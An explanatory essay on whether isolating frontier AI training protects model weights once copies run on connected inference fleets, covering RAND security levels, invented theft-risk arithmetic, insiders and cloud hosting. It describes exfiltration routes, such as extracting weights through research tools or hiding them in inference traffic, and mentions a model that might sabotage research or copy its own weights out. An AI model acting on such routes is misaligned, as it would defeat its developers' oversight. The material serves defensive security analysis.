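# Isolated AI training and connected inference: does deployment undo the protection?

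## Training, inference and the copies of a model's weights

Isolated AI training means training a model on a cluster of computers with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, a separation engineers call an air gap. Governments have long used air gaps for classified systems, and some security researchers now want the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to adopt them too. But a trained model earns money or speeds up research only when it runs, and most of the machines that run models today are connected to outside networks.

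A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights* (or parameters), which training adjusts little by little until the model's outputs become useful. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce outputs, including every answer to a user and every step an AI agent takes on a task. The *inference fleet* is all the machines, often in many data centres, that hold copies of the weights and serve outputs. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before release or without any release. *Exfiltration* is the unauthorised removal of data, here mainly weights, from where its owner keeps it.

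### How large the file is, and why it is enough

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Most leading American developers keep both numbers to themselves, but the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can do the sum. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger model, Pro, and 284 billion for the smaller one, Flash. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision in training, Pro would fill 3.2 terabytes. DeepSeek stores the bulk of the parameters in a 4-bit format, which is half a byte each:

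1,600,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 800 gigabytes

The real download is slightly bigger, because some weights keep a higher precision and the 4-bit format needs extra scaling numbers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, recorded 865 gigabytes for Pro and 160 for Flash, or about 0.54 and 0.56 bytes per parameter. Either would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive.

Whoever has that file can run the model. During inference, a program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next word. No step in this arithmetic requires the developer's permission or help. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other requirements: computing power for inference, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's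 architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. The report also cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how outside engineers took the model's 48 published files and, without DeepSeek's help, got it working on a single server with an older generation of AMD chips. Those chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the engineers had to write software that unpacked the weights as the model ran. A thief with a closed model's weights would start with less information, since DeepSeek also publishes its architecture. RAND did not consider this much of a barrier, because the architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

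The developer's safeguards would not last long either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of them are built into the weights, so a thief could remove them and then redistribute the model.

### From the training cluster to the inference fleet

Developers do not publish how many copies of their weights exist or where they are kept, so the counts below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on how such systems work.

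During the first and longest phase of training, the weights change constantly. They sit in the memory of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The training program periodically saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. A long run can leave dozens or hundreds of checkpoints, nearly all stored beside the cluster. A small team of engineers needs access, and the cluster needs little from outside. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens of text. At around four bytes a token, that is about 130 terabytes, which staff could carry in on fewer than ten large hard disks.

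A second phase, post-training, turns the raw model into a useful one and produces more sets of weights. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or work as an agent, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. The developer of one released model may therefore also hold several full-size models that it never releases. More people work on post-training than on the first phase, and some of the training has the model write code or use tools, so the machines need at least a place to run that code.

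Next, before release, staff and sometimes outside specialists test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They need the model's answers but seldom its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for highly secure laboratories, lists the activities that do require direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the study of a model's inner workings. A tester's laptop therefore doesn't need access to the weights, but the machine that runs the model does. A handful of running copies is enough for most tests, but testers also want variants of the model, commonly *helpful-only* versions, which lack the usual refusals.

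Internal deployment often starts during testing. Employees use the new model to write code, run experiments and monitor other models, so the machines running it connect to the company's code, data and internal network, and often through these to the internet. The number of running copies depends on how much staff use the model; dozens or hundreds seems a fair guess for a large laboratory. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of such models, lists other kinds of internal model, including those built only for internal workflows and *model organisms*, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The essay cites Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 as an example of a company publicly accounting for its internal models, but even that report groups them by model name and does not list each variant.

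Before a large release, engineers convert the weights for serving, usually by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. Different chips work best with different formats, so one model can exist as several files, and a thief would need only one of them. Quantisation can be quick, and a company other than the one that trained the model can do it. In August 2026 DeepSeek released an updated Pro, whose weights Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, put at 893 gigabytes. By 27 August NVIDIA (2026) had published its own quantised version.

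After training, the developer copies the finished weights to the servers that run inference. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts the two stages. In training, the parameters are short-lived and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. In inference, the finished weights sit on many machines in many places, often on hardware that the developer rents from a cloud company and does not physically control. Each server loads the weights into its accelerators when the service starts and keeps them there, unchanged, for as long as it runs. The servers must accept requests from customers around the world, so there is a path, however well guarded, from the internet to a machine that holds the weights.

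During inference, copies number in the thousands. Suppose one copy of an 865-gigabyte model occupies eight accelerators, which leaves some memory for users' conversations. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would then hold 12,500 copies. If engineers spread each copy over 64 accelerators, which can be more efficient, the fleet would hold about 1,560. Some developers also let customers run the model on their own premises, so those copies are no longer in the developer's possession.

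The number of copies matters because a thief needs only one. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the routes to the weights, and warns that a single neglected copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. The number of people with access is more contentious. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that it must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

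### Secret, unaltered, under control

"Protecting the weights" can mean at least three things, and a measure that achieves one may do little for another.

The first is secrecy, which means that nobody outside the developer's circle obtains a copy. RAND's 2024 report is about secrecy and deals only with theft, copying and mimicry. If someone steals the weights from any machine in the fleet, they are no longer secret on any other machine, and the developer cannot take the file back.

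A defender may also want to keep the weights unaltered, which security engineers call integrity. An intruder who changes the weights, or poisons the data used to train them, could make the model perform worse or plant a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase, all without stealing anything. Tampering with the weights on one server affects only that server's users, and the developer can detect it by comparing the file with a trusted original. But if someone tampers with the training run, the trusted original is itself corrupt, and so is every later copy.

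Control, the third aim, means that the model runs only in the places, for the users and for the purposes that the developer allows. It can fail even if the weights stay secret and intact. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. The essay says that the group used the model but does not suggest that anyone took the weights. The model itself could also undermine control. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their draft does not yet contain measures specific to it. Their stated objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional three in computer security. Availability means that the system keeps working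 for those entitled to use it, and it plays a smaller part in the dispute over isolation.

### RAND's five levels and where the laboratories stand

Most discussion of how well a laboratory guards its weights uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Examples |
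|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
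| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations to which the strongest states give priority |

The wording in the table gets more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most of its attackers, whereas for SL5 RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim this. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as having the equivalent of 1,000 experts, knowledge years ahead of what is public, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

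The leading laboratories do not publish a security level that outsiders can check, so assessments of where they stand are informed guesswork. Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reviews the companies' own statements. It describes Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 as credible, offers a guess that OpenAI was slightly above that, and disputes xAI's assurance that it could keep its critical model information from a motivated non-state thief.

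*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the April 2026 incident, gives a slightly higher estimate than Thiergart's, putting the frontier companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It also credits Anthropic with a few measures of the kind that SL4 requires, such as allowing only approved programs to run. The difference may reflect a year of progress, or just different judgments by two outside observers. SL3 looks generous in one respect, because that level should protect against insiders, and the same essay reports that strangers got in through a contractor's access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives no single figure. It finds that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments on security.

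In 2026, most leading AI developers are probably between SL2 and SL3, with a few SL4 measures, and other developers are weaker. It is much clearer that none has reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach it. The Task Force's draft standard aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, with both training and internal deployment on an air-gapped network. RAND's version of SL5 also isolates the weights from outside networks, but makes an exception for serving customers.

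A developer can train a model behind an air gap, but getting much use from it today normally means loading the weights onto networked machines. Does isolating the training still protect anything that matters, or does the later exposure remove most of the protection?

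## The argument that deployment undoes isolation, premise by premise

The case against isolating only the training cluster is short enough to set out in full:

1. A model is useful only when someone runs it, and most uses need a network.
2. The copies on connected machines are worth as much to a thief as the original on the training cluster.
3. Those copies are less well protected than a copy on an isolated cluster.
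4. A capable thief takes the least protected copy.

Isolating training alone therefore adds little protection against theft. We can call this the *argument from deployment*. It concerns whether the weights stay secret, not whether anyone has altered them. The premises are mostly true by degree (a copy can be worth nearly as much, or be slightly less well protected), so the conclusion is too. Some arithmetic helps to show how small the added protection might be.

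### The risk in numbers

Let p_training be the chance that someone steals the weights from the training cluster, and p_fleet the chance that someone steals them from anywhere in the inference fleet. The weights stay secret only if neither theft happens. If the two are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p_training) × (1 − p_fleet), and so:

risk of theft = 1 − (1 − p_training)(1 − p_fleet)

The values below are invented. If the risk is 10% for training and 30% for the fleet, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. The other rows show the combined risk when the developer improves one side or both.

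| Invented case | p_training | p_fleet | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side improved | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Training isolated | 1% | 30% | about 31% |
| Fleet hardened | 10% | 3% | about 13% |
| Training isolated and fleet hardened | 1% | 3% | about 4% |
| Training isolated, no fleet copy at all | 1% | 0% | 1% |

A tenfold cut in the training risk takes six points off the total, while a tenfold cut in the fleet risk takes off 24. On these numbers, a developer who can afford only one of the two cuts should reduce the fleet risk, which is the most persuasive form of the argument from deployment.

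But the table also shows that once the fleet is hard to steal from, isolating the training cluster lowers the risk from 13% to 4%, removing about two thirds of what was left. In general, isolation lowers the risk by the cut in p_training multiplied by (1 − p_fleet), which is 6.3 points with the weak fleet and 8.7 with the strong one. Isolating training therefore helps more as the fleet's security improves, so the argument works against isolating training *alone* but gives no reason to leave it out of a larger plan.

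The risk across the fleet can be high even if every site is well run. If twenty sites each have a 1.8% chance of losing the weights, the chance that at least one of them does is about 30%, again assuming independence.

That assumption may not hold. One stolen administrator's password, one corrupt employee or one sabotaged software update might open both the training cluster and the fleet. The two thefts would then tend to happen together, and the total risk would be lower than the formula gives. If anyone able to steal from the training cluster could also steal from the fleet, the risk would be the larger of the two numbers, 30%, and isolating training would change nothing. Thieves who give up on the isolated cluster may also put their effort into the fleet instead, and if that raises p_fleet from 30% to 36%, the total is back at 37%. Both effects strengthen the argument that deployment undoes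 isolation.

Almost no real estimates exist to replace the invented ones, and the nearest substitute is opinion. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that 21 of 27 participants polled at a November 2024 security workshop agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. The share of participants who agreed is not the probability of a theft, and the poll did not cover which copy the state would take.

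### The months before release

The formula gives a theft the same weight whenever it happens, but a theft before deployment may do more harm. At that stage, rivals have not seen the model, the developer may still be testing it, and nobody has had time to prepare for what it can do. Thieves cannot take the model from the public fleet during this period, because the developer has not yet loaded a copy there.

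Suppose, with more invented numbers, that a theft before release does 10 units of harm and a theft afterwards does 2. Let the whole of the training risk fall before release and the whole of the fleet risk after it, and count only the first theft. The expected harm is then:

- without isolation: 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 2 = 1.54
- with isolated training: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.30 × 2 = 0.69

Isolating the training cluster now removes 55% of the expected harm, although it still lowers the chance of theft by only six percentage points. If early thefts matter most, isolating the training cluster is therefore much more important than the first table suggests.

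The weakness in this reply is internal deployment, which usually starts before release and on connected machines. If those internal copies carry a 10% risk of their own in the months before release, the expected harm is 2.39 without isolated training and 1.62 with it, a fall of just under a third. Isolation would cover the whole period before release only if staff and testers also used the model inside the isolated network, or waited until release to use it.

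### Whether useful work needs a network

The first premise is that a model has to run to be of use and that running it needs a connection to the outside. Only the second claim is contentious. It is plainly true for commercial products, and RAND's working assumption in its 2024 report on securing weights was that common uses need the model to be available online, which limits how far anyone can isolate it.

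Some models never become products, though. DeepSeek, for example, trains specialist models only to teach a single released model. A developer could go further and train a very large model purely as a teacher. The teacher would generate answers inside the isolated cluster, and the developer would train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. Only the smaller model would reach the fleet, so the developer could use the teacher every day without putting its weights on any machine with an outside connection.

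Research is potentially a much bigger exception. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage, a frontier model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from serving customers. Their design lets the model do this research without any outside connection. The air-gapped network can include several data centres and even remote offices, joined by encrypted links. The weights stay in sealed enclaves, and the experiments the model proposes run in confined environments elsewhere on the same network.

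A few outside customers might also accept an isolated service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models at SL5 and claims engineers could build them today with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them awkward for most other purposes.

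Developers could do all of this, but a defender of the argument can fairly answer that they don't do it now. A company that funds its next training run from sales cannot easily withhold its best model from customers while competitors sell theirs. A distilled model also keeps much of what made its teacher worth stealing, since otherwise there would be no point in making it. The claim that internal research will overtake sales in value may well be right, but it is a forecast, and it comes from people who are designing a standard for that situation.

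So the first premise is true for products but false for models that the developer keeps internal. How much those internal models matter depends on the developer. If a company mostly sells access to its strongest model, isolation covers a short part of the model's life. If it keeps that model for research, isolation could cover nearly all of the model's life, provided the research also happens on the isolated network.

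### What a copy on a server is worth

The second premise looks hard to fault if the fleet runs the same weights that came out of training, since a stolen copy works as well as the original. Converting the weights to a smaller number format changes little. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only four bits per weight, because such versions still perform decently.

It is less clear what a thief gains from part of the file. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give dangerous capabilities. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which studies how far a thief could shrink a model before sending it out, instead assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. Neither claim is based on a measurement. RAND advises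 leaving a wide margin by treating the effective size of the weights as at least ten times smaller than the real one.

The better objection is that the fleet may not hold the same model as the isolated training site. If the developer serves a smaller, distilled version, a thief who breaks into the fleet gets only that version. The protection depends on the gap in ability between the two models, which the developer has a commercial reason to keep narrow. There is no such protection when the flagship product is the full-size model.

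A training site also holds things that a serving site doesn't need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes training centres as an unprecedented concentration of value, because they hold the weights, the proprietary algorithms and the training data together. A thief who takes the training code and data along with the served weights can run the current model and is also some way towards building the next one. A training site can also hold checkpoints saved before the developer added refusals and other safeguards. Stealing one of these spares the thief the work of removing the safeguards, and it may be a better starting point for further training. RAND points out that checkpoints can remain after a run without anyone remembering they exist.

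Isolation protects bulky assets, such as the data and the checkpoints, much better than it protects ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that research insights live in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak in a conversation. Dean's forecast estimates that stealing the most important secrets might take a kilobyte a month, against two terabytes for the weights. The forecast describes this as a millionfold difference, but its own figures give a two billionfold one. An air gap around the training cluster does almost nothing to prevent such a small leak if the researchers think and write outside it.

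The second premise therefore holds for a thief who wants to run the current model, at least where developers serve the full-size version. It does not cover everything a thief might want, and a rival that hopes to build its own models has good reason to prefer the training site.

### Which machines are easier to guard

The third premise, that fleet copies are less well protected, is the most open to dispute, partly because the same facts support both sides. Jain and colleagues, who study how to hide weights in the memory of rented accelerators, call inference "both a high-risk and the most tractable phase" for protecting weights with software. The risk is high because the copies are widely spread, often within reach of a cloud provider's staff, but protecting them is tractable because the weights on a server never change.

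That stability also helps a thief because, as Jain and colleagues note, an intruder can read the same memory repeatedly and piece together a whole model from partial captures. Someone who slowly copied the live weights during a training run would end up with fragments of many slightly different models. A thief working slowly at a training site would therefore have to take a saved checkpoint.

Inference is arguably easier to secure than research because it requires much less access to the weights. A server that answers customers only needs to take in text, run one fixed calculation and send text back, and RAND's recommendations for SL3 would limit its access to the weights to those functions. In research, fine-tuning requires extra functions that pass information backwards through the model, and many popular tools for debugging or studying a model's inner workings give users the weights themselves.

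It is hard to write a research tool that can't leak a model's weights. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight when the user supplies its position in the file. A short program can call the function for every position and recover the whole model. A tool that lets researchers score the model by any formula has the same weakness, because a skilled engineer can choose formulas that reveal the weights. Researchers constantly write new tools, and a security team would have to check each one for ways to extract the weights. The program on a production server changes less often, and the team needs to check each version only once.

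A narrow task also makes odd behaviour easier to spot. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes the worst case, in which an intruder fully controls the inference server, and identifies two advantages for the defender. The weights are very large, and the server's work is predictable because it consists of multiplying matrices and outputting text. The intruder's main advantage is that the weights can be hidden in the traffic from the enormous number of legitimate requests users make every day.

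Special hardware can also help. The security company Irregular describes *attestation*, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running in a sealed part of the machine. An outside party can then confirm that this is the expected program. Someone must still have checked beforehand that the program doesn't copy the weights elsewhere, which is realistic for a small, fixed program but close to hopeless for a research codebase that changes every hour.

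In practice, software for both training and serving models has had serious security holes. RAND's examples include a malicious package that got into test versions of PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for training models, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Another is ShellTorch, an attack that let outsiders run their own code on a popular program for serving models. A narrow task makes good security possible, but developers still have to build the narrow program. Jain and colleagues report that most inference today runs without even the sealed hardware that Irregular describes, partly because that hardware slows responses by about 10 to 20%.

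The objection also compares a locked-down server with an ordinary research cluster, whereas the premise compares it with an isolated one. Bad code may run on an isolated cluster, but it has no network connection through which to send data out, though it could still help an insider carry data out on a disk. The server needs an open connection to answer requests. RAND concluded in 2024 that standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

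Against the strongest attackers, the premise holds for today's fleets. Against weaker ones, the isolated cluster is probably the best protected, followed by a carefully locked-down server and then a connected research cluster full of experimental code. Isolating training and then letting researchers use the finished weights freely on a connected network would therefore move the weights from the best protected place to the worst.

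The ranking of the most secure setups could eventually change. RAND proposes sealed devices that would hold the weights permanently and do only inference and a limited kind of fine-tuning. They are modeled on the *hardware security module*, the tamper-resistant box that protects the master keys behind secure websites. RAND considers this approach far more robust than the others in its report, including the completely isolated network. Nobody had developed such a device for large models when RAND wrote in 2024. A fleet of them might be safer than many isolated training clusters, in which case the third premise would be false.

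### Whether thieves go where the guard is weakest

The fourth premise assumes that the thief can choose how to attack. This is reasonable for the best-resourced states. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking the systems around the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and judges that eight are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. A state that can try nearly any attack, and has years to do it, can compare the options and pick the easiest. RAND also stresses that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, as one would expect if thieves look for the easiest attack.

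Most attackers have far less choice. A disloyal engineer on the training team can reach the training cluster but has no way into a cloud provider's server hall. A criminal group that finds a flaw in serving software can get into the inference servers but not the training cluster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* models such a thief, who has full remote control of an inference server but no physical access to it. Isolating training would not stop that thief, but it might well stop the engineer, or at least force the engineer to carry something out of the building.

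Insiders are a substantial part of the problem. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at leading US companies could work with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. The forecast also covers a related group, staff with privileged access to research secrets. In that group, five of 1,000 pass information to the other side in December 2024, and 20 of 2,000 do so in December 2026. The starting rate of 0.5% is roughly the share of known spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. These figures are guesses, but they make it hard to treat the threat as a single rational attacker who checks every possible way in.

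Defenders of the argument can reply that many of the same insiders can also reach internal copies of the model on connected machines, so isolating the training cluster removes only one of their routes to it. They can also reply that if the main fear is theft by a rival state, the argument needs only one attacker with a real choice. Both points are fair, so the fourth premise is roughly true of the attacker who worries governments most, but mostly false of everyone else. A developer trying to reach SL3, the level meant to stop insiders and organised crime, may gain more from isolating training than one concerned only with the strongest states.

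The argument from deployment barely applies to tampering. Only an intruder who reaches the training run, or the weights before the developer sends them out, can corrupt every copy of a model. Thousands of badly guarded deployed copies do not make that easier, so preventing tampering remains a reason to isolate training even for someone who accepts all four premises.

One route still leads from the fleet to the training cluster, because a developer who trains on users' conversations gives those users a small influence over the next model. More generally, an air gap stops an intruder from editing files remotely, but it does not stop poisoned text that arrives on the disks with the rest of the training data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it, but they concede that the best available checks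 are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

In Dean's forecast, sabotage drives isolation more than theft does. The scenario's Chinese project moves its staff to an air-gapped zone beside its largest data centre in early 2027 because it fears American cyberattacks. Dean credits extreme isolation and secrecy with keeping that project going at all, yet sabotage still slows it by 40% by December 2027. Chinese sabotage slows the more dispersed American project by only 5%, because the scenario's Chinese AI systems are much worse at hacking. Nobody can check these numbers in advance, but they illustrate that a government might isolate its training for reasons unrelated to where the finished weights go.

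### How fast a stolen model loses value

The invented numbers for the months before release are based on the assumption that an early theft does five times as much harm as a late one. The real ratio depends on how quickly a stolen model goes out of date and on who stole it.

For a rival with a strong AI programme of its own, the obvious measure of what a theft gains is how far behind the rival is. In April 2025 Dean put the American lead over China at around six months and expected it to stay there until early 2027, when, in the scenario, China steals the leading US company's best model. That lead is over the best *internal* American models, so it counts from when a model is finished, not when it is released. Suppose the rival would match a model six months after it is finished, and the developer releases it after three. A theft on the last day of training gains the rival six months, a theft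 on release day gains three, and a theft three months after release gains nothing.

By this estimate, much of the value is gone before the public fleet has a copy. The forecast's definition of security also takes time into account. A developer reaches a given security level for weights if it has a 95% probability of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing them in under two months. A slower theft would not count against the developer, though with a six-month lead it might still give the thief a useful head start.

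A thief without a strong programme could instead download the best open model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that other states might pay over $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts that the weights would be worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. If the gap is that small, a model may lose most of its resale value within a few months.

The saving on training costs shrinks more slowly. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, a model would cost an eighth as much to reproduce after two years. GPT-4's estimated $78 million would fall to just under $10 million, ignoring any change in chip prices. The model would still be worth stealing for somebody who could not get an equivalent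 any other way. Once an open model of the same quality exists, the saving is close to zero, whatever the original cost.

These estimates don't agree on a single rate, and they needn't, because they measure different things: a lead over one rival, a price on the open market and a cost of production. Their dates also differ, since the six-month figure is a judgment from April 2025 and the rate of algorithmic progress is based on models from 2023 or earlier.

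Some of the harm from a theft lasts after better models appear. If the stolen model speeds up AI research, as Dean expects of the models stolen in the scenario, the thief's gains compound, and the thief keeps them after the model is obsolete. A model that could help someone build a weapon remains just as dangerous, although the theft adds less danger once others can download something equally capable. Some of the weights' value to the thief begins only when the model is released, because the thief can use them to search in private for inputs that defeat its safeguards and then try those inputs on the live service.

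The owner may also be slow to find out about a theft. In another of Dean's polls, in January 2025, ten participants gave on average a 47% chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. The sample is very small, but a month's delay in finding out would be a sixth of the supposed lead.

Finally, a hidden foothold in the fleet stays valuable even as each stolen model becomes outdated, because a thief who can copy weights from a production server this spring may be able to copy a newer model's weights in the autumn. Such a thief would get each new model on the day of its release, so the delay would equal the length of the developer's internal testing. If the rival is six months behind and testing takes three months, each theft would move the rival forward by three months. Isolated training would protect the remaining three months of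 the developer's lead, provided internal use stays on the same isolated network.

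## Commercial serving fleets and the people who can reach them

Once a developer releases a model, copies of its weights usually run on machines that belong to several companies. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude, for example, through Anthropic's own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or, since November 2025, Microsoft Foundry. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell models that compete with Claude.

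*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a paper on protecting models on other companies' machines, distinguishes two arrangements. A cloud company may rent out machines, storage and networks on which the developer builds its own service, or it may run the service itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock. In the second case, the cloud company's engineers probably maintain much of the software around the weights, so more of its staff work close to the model.

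### Where the copies are

Cloud companies group their data centres into geographical *regions* and publish lists of the regions where customers can use a given model. Amazon and Google list Claude in regions across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

These lists do not show where the weights are. A listed region may hold no copy, because both companies offer services that let a data centre in one region answer a request sent to another. Amazon calls this cross-region inference, and Google offers a "global endpoint". A single region can also contain several data centres, each with its own copies, so counting regions could overestimate or underestimate the number of data centres that hold the weights.

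A stronger clue is that some customers can require the host to process their requests inside Europe, so there must be copies there. Claude's weights are almost certainly in more than one country and on more than one company's property. Nobody outside those companies can reliably say how many sites have them.

Anthropic is also starting to run more of its own machines. In October 2026, it added physical security for data centres and security for the platforms that run on them to its public list of safety goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). The company expects both to matter more as it builds data centres and expands its "bare-metal" deployments, in which a customer gets a whole machine without the cloud company's usual software layer. This means some outsiders no longer have access, but Anthropic has to do work that Amazon and Google have been doing for many years. Anthropic aims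 to complete most of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

The best-documented plan for hosting in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is to build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle are to operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. A site of that size could serve many users in the region, but the plan does not establish that OpenAI will keep its most capable weights there. If it does, a foreign government will be able to reach the machines, no matter who holds the passwords.

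### Permission, access and custody

A developer gives *authorised access* to the weights when it permits a person or a program to read or copy them. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to approve such access. The group with authorised access can be small because few jobs require the weights themselves.

*Access to the machines* means being able to log in to, or reconfigure, a server that processes the weights. A cloud company's network engineer might have this access without having permission to read the weights or ever visiting the building. Whether the engineer could still obtain the weights depends on how the system separates administrators from the programs they manage.

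Someone with *physical custody* of a server can open it, swap a part or attach equipment to it. A technician who replaces a faulty memory module has custody of the machine for perhaps an hour but may not have an account on it. Guards, contractors and the landlord of a rented building can also have some custody.

A senior executive at the host may have none of these but be able to give orders to people who do. The executive might also be able to switch off the checks that would normally catch one dishonest employee.

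### Who counts as an insider

These distinctions were central to an argument over Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard, or ASL-3. Under the company's May 2025 policy, models held to this standard should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, among others. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. From 14 May it also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined in a footnote as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

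In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. He reasoned that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. The policy covered attacks by corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have one. If a senior executive approved, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and a competent team could use it to extract the weights. Habryka thought Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, but he did not think it had been reckless.

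Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, argued separately that the attacker Habryka described fell under the exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

Habryka objected that "insider" naturally means someone who works at Anthropic, or at most one of its contractors. Karnofsky pointed to the US government's cybersecurity agency, which uses the word for anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources. He then explained that by sophisticated insiders he meant people with authorised access to the *weights*, although the footnote referred to access to the *systems*. He was not sure why the footnote used those words. The three readings give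 different answers to the question of whom the policy promised to guard against:

| Person | Habryka: insiders are Anthropic's own people | Karnofsky: the exclusion needs authorised access to weights | The footnote, if cloud staff count as insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with authorised access to weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud employee with authorised access to weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
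| Cloud technician who can reach the machines but has no such permission | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Habryka had expected the exclusion to apply to 50 to 100 people, but guessed that it would apply to 2,000 or 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at those companies had authorised access, and thought that Anthropic's own staff outnumbered those who did.

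Karnofsky's clarification weakened his first reply. If cloud staff without permission to read the weights were still covered, then most of an espionage team drawn from those staff was covered too. The remaining factual question was whether such people could get the weights out. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security. Habryka based his view on what cloud data centres normally do and had not seen Anthropic's arrangements.

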